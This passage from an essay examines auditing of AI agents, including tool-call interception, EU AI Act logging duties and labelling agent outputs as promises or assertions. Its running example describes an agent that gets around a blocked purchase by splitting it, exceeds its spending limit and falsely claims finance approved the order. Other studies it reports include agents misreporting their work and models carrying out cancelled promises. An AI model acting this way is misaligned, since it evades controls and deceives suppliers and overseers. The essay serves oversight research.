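Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Suppose a policy check blocks the $5,400 order and the agent then places two smaller ones. A log that records only successful actions shows two ordinary purchases and leaves out the blocked attempt, which suggests that the agent was getting around the limit.

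One ranking of evidence integrity has four levels, from lowest to highest: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An append-only log doesn't let anyone delete entries. Hash chaining ranks higher, but by itself it can't reveal that entries were removed from the end of the log. An auditor should therefore check whether a signed and chained log is also append-only rather than infer this from its rank.

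To show that better records are practical, Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It checks each call for signs of danger, applies policies, then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also keeps a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A request to a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second request.

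Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Attackers who knew how it worked might still get past it. Its records show which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so it only partly solves the problem of attributing responsibility.

The 8.3 milliseconds covers checking tool calls, but not deciding whether an e-mail contains a promise. If that required another request to a language model, it could add a second or more to each message. The delay would hardly matter for a few e-mails to suppliers, but it would for an agent that sends thousands of messages an hour.

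Nian and colleagues also considered what an auditor could do if the logs were missing. One method hides statistical signals in each agent's text, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. It can't show whether an agent followed the rules, and it can't repair an altered record. For the claim about finance, it might show which agent wrote the sentence, but not whether anyone had approved the order.

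### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes logging a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to:

- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
- monitor the system after it goes on the market;
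- monitor how the organisations that use it are operating it.

The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

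These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, which include recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. Amendments in 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The duties now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

An agent that only buys warehouse stock probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 12 wouldn't apply to it. A system that scores loan applicants, as SCHUFA's does, would generally be high-risk. Its log would have to support monitoring and help to identify risks, but Article 12 doesn't require separate categories for recommendations, assertions or promises.

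Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or signatures. Racioppi argues that being able to show that logs are complete and unaltered is what matters under the article. That is a sensible aim for evidence a company may need in a dispute, but it goes further than the article's wording, which requires automatic recording but doesn't specify how to protect the records from tampering by the company that keeps them.

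## Whether to label each act, and who should assign the label

Most current logs would record the purchasing agent's promise to pay and its false statement about finance as two uses of the same e-mail tool. The case for labelling each output by the kind of act it is rests on four premises:

1. Who must answer for an output, and for what, depends on the kind of act it is.
2. An investigator can't reliably work out the kind afterwards from an ordinary log.
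3. A person or program can assign the kind reliably when the agent produces the output.
4. A recorded label changes what people or software do.

### Testing the premises

Responsibility depends on the kind of act, since a firm can revise a forecast but has to keep a promise. It usually also depends on other things, such as who performed the act and whether they had the authority to. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of the word "foul" at a soccer match. The referee changes the state of the game by saying it, a player who says it changes nothing, and a fan who posts it online can only inform or misinform readers. Similarly, an investigator who finds the label "approval" in a log still has to find out who approved the order and whether they had the power to.

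An investigator can classify some outputs after the fact more easily than others. If the output comes from a tool with one narrow job, the tool's name is usually enough to classify it, but an agent's reasoning is much harder to classify. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model each labelled the same 56 steps from eight agent runs. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. With only one human annotator, we can't tell from these figures who was right, but an investigator would get quite different accounts of the same run from the two.

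If a classifier can recognise "we will pay within 30 days" as a promise today, it can do so equally well next year, provided someone has kept the text. This makes it hard to claim both that a program can assign the kind at the time and that nobody can recover it later. Labelling at the time helps only if information would otherwise be lost, or if someone wants to act before the message goes out. Information does get lost, since a log may leave out the text or store only a hash, the firm may change the agent's permissions, and people forget who was meant to decide. Nian and colleagues make a similar point about timing. They divide audit mechanisms into those that detect, enforce and recover, and argue that no single approach is enough because each has different information and a different chance to intervene.

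The best evidence that a record changes behaviour concerns promises. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put AI assistants into simulated team chats. In a typical case, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final, and someone later cancels the request. Only Alice, a person she has named or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise. Rank alone does not give anyone that authority. The models made two opposite errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person who requested it cancelled, often after acknowledging the cancellation. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, because an unauthorised colleague told them to.

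Telling the models whom they had made the promise to made them less likely to obey the wrong person. But it didn't stop them from carrying out cancelled promises, and three of the four models tested did so more often. They also needed to know whether the promise was still open. When models kept their own ledger of commitments, four out of five stopped carrying out cancelled ones. For gpt-6-luna, adding the ledger to a written policy raised accuracy from 49% to 83%.

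The word "promise" in a log would therefore probably have little effect unless the log also showed whether the promise was open, kept or cancelled. The experiment tested models that read their own records, so it is weaker evidence about how a manager or supplier would respond to a label.

### Present-day proposals

Several recent proposals would record what kind of act an agent performs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a message format for language-model agents with eight types: inform, request, propose, accept, reject, query, confirm and failure. The content is ordinary language, and the type appears as a line in the receiving model's prompt. The format, published as sample code, has no type for promises, so the purchasing agent would have to send both the statement about finance and the promise to pay as "inform", unless it made the promise by accepting a proposal from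 the supplier.

*When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean*, an essay in the newsletter Trust Unlocked, argues that agent protocols should distinguish requests, promises and assertions. It says current protocols treat both "I'll handle this" and "the task is complete" as just data. The essay combines speech act theory with Mark Burgess's promise theory, in which an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Under that theory, the purchasing agent couldn't promise that the accounts department will pay. The essay doesn't report a trial of such a protocol.

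FPF, a modelling specification published on GitHub, offers a more detailed design. Its *A.2.9 — U.SpeechAct (Communicative Work Object)* defines a speech-act record that lists an accountable performer, one or more types of act, the time, what the act affects and where the evidence is. A document can't be the performer, so "the policy approves" isn't a valid entry. In one worked example, the chair of a review board approves a software change. Before installing the change, the deployment system checks for an approval from the last 90 days. FPF supports the design with worked examples, not a trial.

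Neves, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, went further and built a system for pharmacies. It classifies statements about medicines by their force, such as indication, contraindication, warning and precaution, and uses a separate category, silence, when the official sources don't address a question. Software helps read the documents, and human curators validate the results. The system holds more than 16,000 official documents but only 38 curated sets of evidence, covering five medicines. Its sources are official texts, which are probably easier to classify than an agent's improvised e-mails.

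Other designs record more than the type of act. *CoordX Types* (2026) proposes a single object, held by every party, that contains the rules of an exchange, its record and the resulting obligations. Two Internet-Drafts from July 2026, both individual proposals, address other parts of the problem. *AIDP* (Vandoulas, 2026) separates an agent's declared intent, authority, execution and observed result into steps that others can verify. In *Confidential Agent Messaging*, Chapman (2026) wants recipients to have lasting evidence of what another party's agent asserted, because a secure connection authenticates the connection but not the statements sent over it.

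### Four ways to assign a label

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* format has the sending agent choose the type, while the pharmacy system relies on curators. There are two other options, and each would handle the statement about finance differently:

| Who or what assigns the label | Advantage | Weakness | Likely label for "finance has approved this order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | It has the whole conversation and needs little extra computing | A mistake in the output can carry over into the label | Assertion, or wrongly "observation" |
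| Software, from the tool used | It gives the same answer every time | It can't tell one e-mail from another | "E-mail sent" |
| A separate classifier | It reads the words, and the firm can test it | It makes errors, and each message costs money | Assertion |
| A person | They can ask finance | They are slow and get tired | Assertion, perhaps with a note that it is false |

Having agents label their own acts takes the least work, but those labels are the hardest to trust. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file would presumably have labelled that claim an observation, which would have made it look better supported.

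Software is more reliable when it controls what the agent can do. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents can only propose changes. A supervising program checks each proposal against fixed rules, accepts or rejects it, and adds exactly one entry to a permanent log. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but together they exceed it, so the program has to refuse one. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, and supplies working code for healthcare billing and the disclosure of security flaws.

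In such a system, "proposal" is an accurate label because the agent cannot act on its own. The purchasing agent's $5,400 order would have remained a proposal until the supervising program compared it with the limit. The proof depends on people having written the right rules, and it covers only changes that pass through the supervising program. If the agent can also send e-mails freely, the supplier will still receive the promise to pay.

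To classify that e-mail, a person or a model has to read it.

### How reliably people and models classify speech acts

Researchers have labelled conversations by speech act, or by similar categories called dialogue acts, for decades. *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech* reports agreement (kappa) of 0.80 between people who applied 42 labels to telephone calls. According to *The Influence of Context on Dialogue Act Recognition* (2015), researchers had first reduced a more detailed set of labels, partly to get higher agreement.

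With a clear scheme, models can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. For *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), two people and GPT-4o labelled 105 turns of conversation using a scheme that was new to all of them. *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025) also found high agreement between people and slightly lower agreement between people and a model.

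Labelers generally agree less when there are more categories. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* compared a model's labels with human ones on 85 sentences from online discussions (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026). *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* tested labels for what AI agents do during a run, with 10 broad actions such as planning and executing, 46 narrower ones and 120 very specific ones (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

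Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) reports agreement on labels for students' messages to a chatbot. Two annotators who refined the instructions together reached a kappa of 0.91 on the eight broad labels. When two more people joined them with only the final instructions, average agreement on the same messages fell to 0.74. On new messages that nobody had discussed, it was 0.58.

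| Material and scheme | Kappa between people | Kappa between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls, 42 labels | 0.80 | – |
| 105 turns of conversation, new scheme | 0.84 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Dialogue acts in the deductive coding study | 0.95 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Online discussions, 5 classes | – | 0.88 |
| Online discussions, 51 speech acts | – | 0.53 |
| New student messages, 8 labels | 0.58 | 0.58 |
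| New student messages, 31 labels | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Agent runs, 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 |
| Agent runs, 46 actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Agent runs, 120 actions | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 |

For agent runs, the human figures come from 90 quotations and the model figures from a separate comparison on 36, so small differences between the columns mean little. The student messages may be the best guide to what would happen if two firms adopted the same labels, because the firms' staff would share the written definitions but not the discussions in which the designers settled the hard cases.

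Agreement can also be high overall but much lower for one label. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a vote among three models to label people's messages to an AI assistant. Agreement with a researcher's labels, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for requests for a solution but 0.56 for questions that revealed a gap in knowledge. A firm that wants to find promises should therefore test the promise label separately.

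#### Speech acts in a deception game

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of agents playing Among Us, two people and two models (Gemini and ChatGPT) first labelled 50 messages by Searle's classes. The two people agreed with each other on 72% of the messages, Gemini agreed with the people on 72%, and the two models agreed with each other on 62%. Gemini then labelled all 34,882 valid messages three times. The three runs agreed on only 40.9% of the messages, although at least two runs agreed on nearly all the rest.

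The paper calls this minor variation, but it is hard to reconcile with the main finding that 98% of the messages were directives. If all three runs had produced that result, at least 94% of the messages would have received the same label every time. In at least one run, a large share of the messages must therefore have received a label other than directive.

The human labels raise a similar doubt. The two people disagreed on 14 of the 50 messages, and in each case at least one of them chose a label other than "directive". So one of them must have used other labels for at least seven messages, or 14% of the sample, compared with about 2% in the final results. Gemini was much more consistent when it sorted deceptive messages into types (87.2% identical), which suggests that the speech-act categories were part of the problem. A firm using a classifier like this might miss many of the statements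 and promises its agent makes.

### Objections and replies

People often word one kind of act as if it were another. *Contemporary Agent Technology* gives the example "The window is open", which could be information, a request to close it or a warning about the cold. Yuan and colleagues give a harder example from an online argument, in which someone writes "Yeah, you're right" and then credits the other person with a right to redefine terms as they please. The words express agreement, but readers would take them as criticism. Developers can reduce this problem by instructing agents to write "please ship on Friday" instead of "Friday would be convenient". A mismatch between the label and the wording can also serve as a warning. If an agent labels a message a forecast but a classifier labels it an order, the software can hold it for review.

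A sentence can also perform several speech acts at once. "Finance has approved this order, so please ship today" is both a statement and a request. FPF therefore allows a record to list several types, or several records to share the same text. This largely meets the objection, but a cautious classifier could apply every label to every message. Requiring a separate reason for each label would discourage that.

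The same message may count as a different act depending on who reads it. If the agent copies its manager into an e-mail to a supplier, "we will pay within 30 days" makes a promise to the supplier but only informs the manager. Recording the addressee solves most such cases within one firm. Between firms, a shared word can mislead, because one supplier may write "confirmed" to mean that it will deliver, while another may mean only that it has read the message. FPF requires an explicit rule before anyone relies on a label from a different context, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) suggests that open systems of agents may need a shared vocabulary for accountability.

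More troublingly, firms may choose labels to escape blame. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that describing AI systems as agents can shift blame from the companies that build them to the systems themselves. A log entry such as "assertion by the agent" could have the same effect if it doesn't name the firm. Calling an order a "recommendation" could shift the blame to the manager, which is close to Suchman's concern about who defines the categories. Checking the label against the time the manager had to answer offers some protection. A misleading internal label is probably a greater risk to an employee than to the supplier, because it has little legal effect on the supplier.

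People may ignore the labels. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) says that a field in FIPA's messages for naming the shared vocabulary was "merely a label", because agents had no way to reconcile different vocabularies. A label is more likely to matter if software acts on it, for example by holding every promise until someone approves it.

But then the classifier's mistakes matter too. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, 20 of which contain promises, and the classifier catches 90% of the promises but also flags 5% of the other messages. It would hold 18 messages with a promise and 49 without one for review. Two promises would get through, and the reviewer would see mostly false alarms, which tend to make people careless.

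The last objection is that labelling takes time and money. Eight graduate students spent three months labelling the 1,155 telephone conversations described above. Models are cheaper. *EduBehaviors* (2026) used five models to label what teachers said, with annotation costs ranging from $6.74 to $193.49, but the median agreement between models was only 0.52. FPF acknowledges that its records take extra work and suggests starting with a few types, such as "approve", "revoke" and "notify". A firm could also label only the outputs that reach outsiders or change something, which would be three of the six in the purchasing run.

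### One label or several fields

The objections about multiple forces, audiences and blame all arise partly because a single label has to answer several questions. A record could instead have four fields:

- source: the evidence for the content, with a link to it;
- force: what the agent does with the words, such as stating, advising or promising;
- effect: what changes outside the conversation;
- authority: who allowed the act, and within what limits.

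The source field needs more than a standard provenance record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that older models such as PROV don't fully capture the claims an agent generates, its reasons for calling a tool or its messages to other agents.

The table shows the purchasing run labeled both ways, for a case in which the agent never searched for an approval and the firm had given it a spending limit but no rules about what to tell suppliers. The single-label column includes "derivation" and "promise" as well as the original four labels.

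| Output | Single label | Source | Force | Effect | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads that 120 units are in stock | Observation | The stock tool's response | None until reported | None | Permission to read stock records |
| Works out that the stock lasts 8 days | Derivation | The stock count and average sales | None until reported | None | None needed |
| Advises ordering 450 units | Recommendation | The forecast and the delivery time | Advice | None | The manager decides |
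| "Finance has approved this order" | Assertion | None | Statement | None directly | No rule about reporting approvals |
| Places the order | Execution | The forecast and the agent's own advice | Offer to buy | The supplier has an order for $5,400 | Limit of $5,000, exceeded |
| "We will pay within 30 days" | Promise | None | Promise | The firm owes payment by a date, if the supplier accepts | No rule about payment terms |

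With separate fields, the firm can fill in each one differently. Software can fill in the effect from tool results and the authority from the firm's settings. It can also link a statement to its source when the agent cites a stored record. Only the force always requires someone or something to interpret the words. A classifier could do that for routine messages, and a person for messages that would commit the firm. If the agent's own model supplies a value, the record should show that.

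Filling in four fields creates four chances to make a mistake instead of one. An empty field is also ambiguous unless the record distinguishes "none" from "not checked".

#### Where careful annotators would disagree

Even with written definitions, two careful people could label the purchasing run differently:

| Output | One annotator | The other annotator | With separate fields |
|---|---|---|---|
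| The stock count, reported to the manager | Observation, because it matches the tool's response | Assertion, because the manager will rely on it | They can agree, because source and force are separate |
| The 8-day forecast, reported with the advice | Derivation, because the agent calculated it | Recommendation, because its purpose is to prompt an order | They may still disagree about the force |
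| The advice, if the order follows a second later | Recommendation, because of the wording | Notice of an order, because the manager had no time to decide | They may still disagree about the force, but the authority field would show that nobody decided |
| "Finance has approved this order" | Assertion | Assertion and a request to ship | They may still disagree about the hint |
| The order | Execution | Promise, because it offers to pay | They can record both the offer and its effect |
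| "We will pay within 30 days" | Promise | Assertion, if the parties had already agreed on those terms | A link to the earlier terms would help, but they may still disagree |

Broader categories would remove some of these disagreements by hiding the differences. *DRInQ* (2026), which studies what people imply with questions, places "advise" and "order" in one class and "report", "conclude" and "inform" in another. Annotators using that scheme would agree that the stock count, the forecast and the statement about finance are all assertives, but an investigator could not tell from that label where each came from.

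#### The false statement about finance

The single label "assertion" shows an investigator that the agent presented the approval as a fact and that someone should answer for it. A true claim of approval would have the same label, so the investigator still has to look for the evidence. If the agent's model had wrongly chosen "observation", the label might be a better clue, because the investigator could search for the matching tool response and find none.

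With separate fields, the investigator can start with the source:

| What the source field contains | Likely explanation | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a record marked "approved" | Finance's system was wrong, or the agent used the record of another order | Finance's records and the order number |
| A link to a search that found nothing | The agent misreported the result | The agent's reasoning and instructions |
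| "None" | The agent probably invented the approval | Why the software let the message go out |
| Nothing at all | The log may be incomplete | Other systems that might hold the evidence |

The authority field adds that nobody had told the agent whether it could report approvals, which is the firm's omission and not the manager's.

An investigator might be able to reconstruct the source without the field. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that uses the records of a finished run to link an agent's claims to the evidence for them. That would help to explain the false statement, but only after the supplier had received it. If the software required a source before sending any statement about an approval, it could stop the message. It would have to open the cited record and check the order number and amount, because the agent could invent the reference as well as the approval.
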